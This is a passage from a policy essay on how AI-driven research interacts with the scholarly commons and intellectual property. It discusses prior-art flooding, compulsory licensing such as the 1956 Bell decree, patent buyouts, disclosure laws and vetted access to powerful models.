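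4. AI also damages the institutions that maintain the commons. Low-quality machine-written work is overwhelming journal editors, Wikipedia's volunteers and the people who maintain free software.

He concludes that AI could do to scholars what enclosure did to villagers, by taking their common wealth and destroying their way of life.

The comparison with enclosure is weakest in implying that people lose access to what is taken. Suppose 20 families graze five sheep each on a common that can feed 100. If a landowner fences off half of it, the families must give up 50 sheep. But if an AI company trains a model on every chemistry paper ever published, chemists can still read all of them. Peter Williams accepts that information isn't used up the way pasture is, and that in a limited sense AI leaves the existing commons untouched. He still thinks the companies' conduct is theft, because they make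 private fortunes from other people's work without consent.

That may be a good argument for paying the writers, but it doesn't explain how training on public papers would concentrate power. Peter Williams himself notes that AI companies all reuse the same public collections of text. Text that every developer can get for free doesn't give any of them an advantage over the others, and if they compete hard enough, much of its value goes to their customers. The cost of writing a text is also a poor measure of how much it adds to a model, since a dull report may have taken as long to write as a brilliant one.

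The fourth premise holds up better, because reviewers' time, like grass, can be used up. Suppose a journal's reviewers can check 100 papers a month. If it receives 100, of which 40 are good, they find all 40. If AI increases submissions to 400, of which 60 are good, and the reviewers check 100 at random, they will find about 15. Readers then get less good research even though more is being produced. Computer-checked proofs reduce this problem in mathematics, though someone still has to decide which theorems are worth reading. No computer can check a biology experiment in the same way.

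Credit for being first is also scarce. OpenAI's model fully solved about 234 problems that mathematicians might otherwise have built their reputations on. This harms the mathematicians more than the public, which gets the theorems sooner. But if fewer people become mathematicians as a result, fewer people outside AI companies will eventually be able to judge what the companies' models produce.

Peter Williams considers the objection that AI companies also give back to the commons, as OpenAI did with its theorems. On this view they are like fertiliser companies, which profit by helping farmers grow more. He answers that scholars mostly don't work for profit, whereas the companies want to make fortunes. That is true, but a theorem is equally free to use whatever its publisher's motive. It matters more whether the companies keep publishing. If they stopped, they would be keeping new knowledge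 private while the old literature stayed open, which would be much closer to enclosure. Anthropic, for example, redacted the evidence about its own research, although it gives safety as one of its reasons.

### Cheap AI as a way into the literature

AI can also make published knowledge usable by more people. A battery company with two chemists could never have read the whole literature on electrolytes, much of which is in specialist language or in Japanese. A model can now find the few relevant papers, translate them and explain which steps are difficult to reproduce. This enlarges the commons for the company, which can now use published research that it couldn't use before.

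Model owners have a commercial interest in spreading this kind of access, and they sometimes provide it for free. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offered 100,000 researchers free use of its models, on the grounds that the benefits of AI "should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs". The first wave of applicants requested up to 65,000 places, and OpenAI held a lottery for 10,000 places. In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the planned total to 200,000 researchers and announced 50,000 new grants.

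The lottery shows that OpenAI controls researchers' access to its models. Villagers had rights to the common that they could at least try to defend, but a researcher with a free account has only what OpenAI chooses to offer. The new grants are also for ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper subscription than Pro, and not for unlimited use of an internal model. Competing models and open weights make this dependence on OpenAI less worrying.

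Cheap AI can therefore help almost everyone and still leave the leader further ahead. If one model makes the battery company's chemists twice as productive and a better one makes its owner's researchers ten times as productive, both groups gain from the same public papers, but the gap between them grows. As with open weights, this gap matters less to a company that needs one good electrolyte than to a university trying to keep up with AI research.

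### Flooding a field with prior art

A company that doesn't want a patent itself may publish a discovery to stop rivals from patenting it, which is called defensive publication. Once the discovery is public, it becomes prior art, and nobody else can patent it as a new invention. The Human Genome Project's 24-hour rule worked partly in this way. In the mid-1990s, the drug company Merck also paid scientists at Washington University to put large numbers of gene sequences in the public domain, where its competitors could use them too.

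AI could do this on a much larger scale. De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest that owners of invention machines might flood a field with prior art to keep their own freedom to operate in it, which would make patents there extremely hard to get. Writing a million recipes of 1,000 tokens each would cost $25,000 at Claude Opus 4.6's price.

Even so, nobody could afford to publish every possible mixture. There are about 75 million ways to choose five ingredients from a list of 100, and writing recipes for all of them would cost about $1.9 million. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten, and writing those recipes would cost more than $400 billion, even before varying the proportions. A company would have to pick the mixtures its rivals were likely to want, and a better model would also help it do that.

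An early attempt was All Prior Art, a project that the artist and engineer Alexander Reben started in 2016. His software recombined text from American patents into descriptions of new inventions and published them online for anyone to use. Most of the descriptions made no sense, but producing millions of them cost almost nothing.

Such text usually fails a legal test called enablement. An earlier publication can block a patent by showing that the invention isn't new, but only if it describes the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it without excessive experimentation. The phrase "a battery that charges in ten minutes in freezing weather" wouldn't block a patent, but a list of salts, solvents and proportions with instructions for mixing them might. The publication must also be reasonably easy for people in the field to find, so a billion recipes in an unsearchable file may not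 count.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues consider it an open question whether machine-written disclosures would be enabling. Disclosures from a model that understands chemistry are much more likely to be enabling than Reben's. American law also helps, because patent examiners may presume that a publication is enabling until the applicant shows otherwise, and the publisher doesn't have to prove that the invention works for its intended purpose. In *Rasmusson v. SmithKline* (2005), the Federal Circuit held that an earlier publication can block a patent on a medical treatment without any evidence that the treatment is effective.

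This could do a lot of harm in drug development. A model could publish instructions for making ten million molecules without anyone testing any of them. If one of them would have cured a disease, a company might be unable to patent the molecule itself and might decide not to pay for trials. This is the free-good problem again, and withdrawing the publication would not solve it. The company might still patent a particular dose or use, or rely on the period of market exclusivity after approval, but these usually protect less than a patent on the molecule.

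In fields where products need little testing, flooding the public domain would help users and thin patent thickets. It would also help companies that can profit without patents. Merck could afford to give gene sequences away because it made its money from drugs, and free sequences meant fewer licences to buy. A start-up with a good battery recipe but no factory would lose more than an established manufacturer, as it would under a higher bar for patents.

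An AI company could also gain by publishing discoveries that others might patent and keeping its best training methods secret. A rival that independently found one of those methods could publish it, but the company with the most chips might still benefit the most.

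## Compulsory licensing and duties to disclose

A company that can choose what to publish will usually keep secret whatever gives it the biggest lead. A state can override that choice without abolishing IP, and the table shows five ways to do so. A compulsory licence is permission to use protected technology without the owner's free consent, usually for a fee. The state either grants the licence itself or requires the owner to grant it.

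| Tool | What outsiders gain | What they may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory patent licence | The right to use an invention | Secret know-how, model weights, compute |
| Antitrust decree | Whatever the decree specifies, such as patents or data | Anything the decree leaves out |
| Patent buyout | Free use of an invention by everyone | Secret know-how, model weights, compute |
| Condition on public funding | Some rights in results that public money helped to produce | Results of privately funded research |
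| Duty to disclose | Information about methods, risks or results | The right to use patented methods, and compute |

A compulsory licence on the battery manufacturer's electrolyte would give a rival nearly everything it needed, because the patent lists the ingredients and the rival already has a factory. A licence on a new magnet might be worth less because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, the supply of the rare earth elements in high-performance magnets is highly concentrated. A licence on a patented way to train AI models could be worth less still if the most important settings are secret and the rival doesn't have the chips.

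### The Bell decree of 1956

In the 1950s, the American telephone company AT&T and its subsidiaries, together known as the Bell System, controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities. One subsidiary, Western Electric, made more than 90% of its telephone equipment. The Justice Department had sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric, but the Bell System had to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and could no longer enter any business other than telecommunications.

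*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. It compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. From 1955 to 1960, the decree increased citations to Bell's patents by 17%. The increase was 32% among individual inventors and young, small companies, but about 6% among everyone else. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had licensing agreements with Bell, so the decree gave them nothing new, and they didn't cite Bell more often. This makes it less likely that something other than the decree caused the increase.

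About 42% of the patents were mainly useful in telecommunications, yet follow-on innovation didn't rise in that field. Anyone could now make a telephone to Bell's designs, but Bell's operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones. One witness told Congress that permission to use a patent was "rather a useless thing" without a market for the product. Follow-on innovation did rise in fields such as measuring instruments and audio equipment, where Bell owned patents but didn't compete.

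The extra patents could have been worth up to $5.7 billion. This upper limit assumes that nobody would have made the citing inventions without the decree. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that compulsory licensing alone can't open a market that a dominant company keeps closed by other means.

Control of compute could shield a leading AI company from rivals, as control of the telephone network shielded Bell. If the company had to license its training methods but kept most of the chips, drug designers and battery makers might benefit a great deal while companies trying to build a rival model gained little. There would also be much less to license, because OpenAI and Anthropic have applied for far fewer patents than Bell had.

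### How much the patents taught

During the First World War, the United States confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents from enemy owners, mostly German companies. Between 1919 and 1926, the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of them to American firms. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) divided nearly 129,000 US chemical patents into 7,248 narrow fields, 336 of which contained at least one licensed patent. It compared how patenting by American inventors changed in those fields and in the rest, and estimated that licensing increased American invention by about 20%. French inventors, who couldn't get the licences, showed no such increase.

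The full effect took eight or nine years to appear because American firms had to learn how to make the chemicals, and the patents often didn't explain enough. During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated patent and failed. The German company BASF had omitted critical information from its patent application for the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives. American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process.

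Such a delay would do more harm in AI. If a training method lost half its value every year, it would retain less than 0.5% of its original value after eight years. But a company with a good AI model might fill the gaps in a patent much faster than a chemist could in 1923, at least where it could test its guesses on a computer.

Bell licensed the transistor and taught its licensees how to make it. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up computer chips, and Bell's researchers invented the first one in 1947. In 1952, while the antitrust case was still under way, Bell offered every company a licence for an advance payment of $25,000. It also held a nine-day symposium, where it taught nearly 40 companies manufacturing techniques as well as theory.

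*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) found that citations to 72 transistor patents then rose by about 135% relative to similar patents. Among companies that had attended a symposium, the increase was about 600%, although these were probably the companies most interested in transistors anyway. About two thirds of the extra citations came from companies that hadn't attended, which could still learn from the books Bell published about the symposia. When the decree abolished the royalties in 1956, citations didn't rise any further.

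The study can't fully separate the effects of the licences and the teaching, because Bell offered both at once. But it suggests that a licence works best when the owner explains the technology, and that a low royalty needn't do much harm.

Bell had reason to teach well because it wanted to appease the government and some of its engineers hoped to learn from other companies' improvements. An AI company that had to license its methods to a direct competitor would have an incentive to teach them badly. A regulator could check that the company had handed over its code, but not nearly as easily that its engineers had mentioned which experiments failed.

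### Buying patents at auction

*Patent Buyouts* (Kremer, 1998) proposes that governments buy patents and let everyone use the inventions. Officials don't know what a patent is worth, so they would estimate its value from other companies' bids in an auction.

Suppose a patented drug will earn its owner $100 million. Patients who can afford its high price will get $50 million of benefit beyond what they pay, and those who can't will miss out on another $50 million of benefit. If the drug sold at cost, patients would get the whole $200 million.

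1. Other drug companies submit sealed bids for the patent. The highest are $100 million, $95 million and $90 million.
2. The government uses the bids to estimate that the patent is worth $100 million to its owner. It doubles this and offers $200 million, because inventions are typically worth at least twice as much to society as to their owners. The owner can accept or refuse.
3. If the owner accepts, the government holds a lottery. Nine times out of ten, the patent enters the public domain. Otherwise the highest bidder gets it and pays the second-highest bid, $95 million.

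The lottery keeps bidders honest, because if they never had to buy anything, they could name any figure. The owner might still bribe one of them to bid $500 million, so Kremer suggests basing the offer on something like the third-highest bid. One dishonest bid would then raise the figure only from $90 million to $95 million, and the owner would need three dishonest bids to raise it much further.

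When the drug enters the public domain, patients gain $150 million, the owner gains $100 million and taxpayers pay $200 million. The net gain of $50 million is the benefit that the high price would have prevented. The larger payment also encourages companies to develop more drugs.

France did something similar in 1839, when it bought the rights to Louis Daguerre's photographic process in return for pensions and released the process to the public. Within months, translators had put his manual into a dozen languages. South Carolina bought the rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin in 1802, but it stopped paying him the next year and had him arrested, before later relenting. Kremer's scheme lets owners refuse an offer partly to protect them from governments that might treat them this way.

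A patent buyout does little to lower the price if the inventor can make the product far more cheaply than anyone else. Suppose a company with enormous data centres patents a training method. It can train a specialised model for $10 million, and its most profitable price is $40 million. Its rivals have to rent scarce chips, so training the same model would cost them at least $50 million. If the government buys the patent and releases it, the company can keep the payment and go on charging $40 million.

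Doubling the buyout price also makes less sense when AI has made an invention so cheap to develop that its patent is already a windfall. The owner could spend the money on chips, so a buyout could let everyone use a discovery and still help the company that made it extend its lead.

Taxpayers might also object, particularly if other countries don't contribute. *The Political Economy of Patent Buyouts* points out that some countries can benefit from the newly public knowledge without paying an equal share of the cost.

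### What the law allows in 2026

The TRIPS agreement permits compulsory patent licences under conditions. Governments must consider each case on its merits, pay the owner adequately and let a court or another independent authority review the decision. The applicant must normally have tried to negotiate a voluntary licence, but Moser and Voena note that governments can waive this requirement in an emergency. Brazil and Thailand have used compulsory licences to obtain HIV drugs. For semiconductor technology, TRIPS allows compulsory licences only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive conduct. The provision covers patents, so governments cannot use it to obtain a model's weights.

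The US government can already use any patented invention, or have its contractors use it, and the owner can sue only for compensation. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, an agency that helped fund an invention can also "march in" and require the owner to license it if, for example, the owner isn't bringing it to market or isn't meeting a health or safety need. No agency did so in the Act's first four decades, though several patient groups petitioned the National Institutes of Health over drug prices. March-in rights don't cover discoveries that AI companies make with their own money.

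The Genesis Mission, a US government programme, could bring more automated research under conditions set by the government. President Trump's executive order of November 24, 2025 instructed the Department of Energy to build a platform combining AI models with the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. The order also called for policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation that would cover the programme's results, including results from AI-directed experiments.

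The order left the department to write those terms, so what the public receives depends on the department's policies and its agreements with individual companies. Under the usual American rules for joint research with a federal laboratory, a company can own the inventions its employees make, while the government gets a free licence for its own purposes. The laboratory can also keep some results confidential for up to five years. If a company discovered an electrolyte on these terms, the army could have batteries made with it, but a rival car maker would need the company's permission. The department could ask for more, such as a licence for every American manufacturer, in return for time on its supercomputers.

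The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025) created a compulsory licence for crises that covers all member states. It took effect on January 19, 2026, according to Chambers' *New EU regulation on compulsory licenses in crisis or emergency situations*. Once the EU has formally declared a crisis, the European Commission can license patents on products needed to deal with it. The Brussels Times' *EU adopts new compulsory licensing rules for crisis management* reports that the licences are a last resort, are limited in scope and duration, and require fair payment to the patent owner.

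According to an announcement carried by Press Club, the negotiators excluded chips, gas and defence products and ensured that owners wouldn't have to disclose trade secrets. ECTA (2025), a European association of trade mark and design specialists, points out that some patents are useless without the owner's know-how. It asks whether licensees could get that know-how under another article, which forbids owners from undermining the licensing process. If they can't, a company might get a licence to make a medicine in a pandemic without learning how to make it well.

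### Making companies disclose or share

Several newer laws require AI companies to disclose information rather than license patents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, though they can redact trade secrets. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the Commission demand technical documents and access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. These laws help governments notice dangers, but they don't let a competitor use the model or copy its methods.

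The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a model's weights, code and training data for testing. This would give access to assets that patent licences do not cover, but only to the government.

Korinek and Vipra also want to help competitors. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a summary of their paper, lists data sharing, disclosure of model architectures and non-discrimination rules like those for public utilities. Under a non-discrimination rule, a model owner with its own battery business would have to serve rival battery makers on the same terms as everyone else. If the rule also covered rival AI developers, it would override the contract terms that forbid customers from building competing models.

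In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on how people use its search engine. He took into account the emerging competition from AI chatbots. Google has appealed. The order covers data that Google had kept to itself, so it goes further than the patent licences in the Bell decree, but it doesn't require Google to share its data centres or AI models.

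A similar order for AI could limit how long a company uses a model internally before letting customers use it. If a company normally keeps each new model to itself for six months and a rule cuts this to two, its researchers would have four fewer months to make discoveries that nobody else could. But the company would decide when a model was finished, so it could avoid the deadline by continuing to label its best model experimental. The order also wouldn't reduce the company's advantage in compute, which would let it run far more copies of the model than its customers could afford.

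### Investment and the price of a licence

Companies may invest less if they expect to share the results. In the earlier example, a $1 billion model earns $150 million a month and is profitable if its lead lasts nine months. If the owner had to license the model after six months and then earned nothing, it would lose $100 million. But if licensees paid it $50 million a month for the next six months, it would make a $200 million profit. Whether a licence discourages investment therefore depends on when it begins and how much the licensees pay.

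The historical evidence is fairly reassuring. Bell's laboratories grew from 10,000 people in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, although Bell shifted its research towards telecommunications, the only business it was still allowed to be in. Watzinger and colleagues think this stability was mostly due to regulation, which let Bell earn a set return on its investment, a guarantee that no AI company has.

Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that the United States' licensing of German companies' patents was associated with a 28% increase in German invention, perhaps because the companies faced more competition. But confiscating patents after a world war is unlikely to change investors' expectations as much as a permanent licensing policy would. An AI company that knew it would have to license every successful model might train fewer models, or keep its best methods out of any document that a regulator could request.

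Governments would also struggle to set a fair price. If a company sells access to a model, a regulator can start from the price ordinary customers pay, but an unreleased model has no such price. Requiring everyone to pay the same wouldn't solve the problem, because the company could charge both its rivals and its own drug-design team $1 million per search, and the team's payment would stay within the company.

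*Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* explores using an invention's market performance to decide how much to pay for it, taking into account that inventors may inflate their sales to get a larger payment. This could work for a drug already on sale. It is harder for a training method that a company uses only internally, because nobody can see how much of the company's revenue is due to it.

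The transistor evidence suggests that the royalty may not need to be exactly right. Bell charged 5% of a transistor's price in 1950 and 2% from 1953, and abolishing the royalty made little difference. A modest royalty on AI methods would probably do less harm than a refusal to license them. The evidence doesn't show what effect a 30% royalty would have.

### Dangerous capabilities and vetted users

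Forcing a company to share the weights of a very capable AI model is riskier than forcing it to license a battery patent, because the model might help someone attack a power station. Each competitor that received the weights would have to protect them from thieves. If each holder had a 5% chance of losing them in a given year, and the risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one theft would rise from 5% with one holder to about 40% with ten. Nobody can recall stolen weights. A duty to publish a much cheaper way of training powerful models would carry a similar risk without any theft.

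This is a good argument against making companies hand over the weights of dangerous models. It is much weaker against sharing an electrolyte or a theorem, or against letting more people use a model that stays on its owner's servers, where the owner can filter requests, keep records and close the account of anyone who misuses it.

A state could therefore require access for vetted users, such as universities, hospitals and smaller companies that meet security standards. Under the Google decree, for example, a competitor qualifies for the data only if it meets security standards, shows that it plans to compete in search and poses no risk to national security. In Europe, the Digital Services Act lets national regulators approve independent researchers to study the internal data of very large online platforms.

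Vetted access would let a university make discoveries with the best model, which a patent licence can't do. It would also let outsiders check a company's statements about what its unreleased models can do. But the university would depend on a company that might not want it as a user, and the company could comply with an order to grant access while putting the university's requests at the back of the queue. To be effective, the order would have to specify a share of computing power as well as access to the model.

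A rival battery maker would also worry that the model owner could read its questions and learn what it was working on. An independent organisation could run a second copy of the model to keep those questions private. On the figures above, a second copy would raise the yearly risk of theft from 5% to nearly 10%. That increase might be acceptable for one well-guarded copy, but the risk would be much less acceptable if every country that wanted its own copy had one.

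### The state as gatekeeper

Someone has to decide who is trustworthy enough to use the best models, and a government that makes this decision gains power over universities and companies. It could favour its supporters or deny access to researchers who study its police.

The history of these tools gives some grounds for concern. In the Bell case, the Department of Defense lobbied to keep the company intact because it depended on Bell's research, and the settlement left a private monopoly in place partly to benefit this powerful customer. Patient groups had tried for decades to persuade agencies to march in over drug prices, without success. Then in August 2025, the Commerce Department said it was beginning the march-in process against Harvard University, which the administration was trying to discipline during a much wider conflict with the university.

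Governments can also demand access for themselves. In its dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make the company supply its model without certain safeguards. If the Pentagon had succeeded, only people working for the government would have gained access to an unrestricted model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a related weakness. Having a model's weights helps officials test it, but also lets the government use it for surveillance without the company's cooperation.

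A legislature could reduce these dangers by publishing the criteria for access, requiring officials to give reasons when they refuse, and letting applicants appeal to a court. It could also split the decision, with a security agency assessing the risk of theft and an independent science body allocating the computing. Every accredited university might qualify automatically unless the government persuaded a judge to exclude it. This would leave officials with less discretion, but it would make it harder to exclude a careless laboratory before it did harm.
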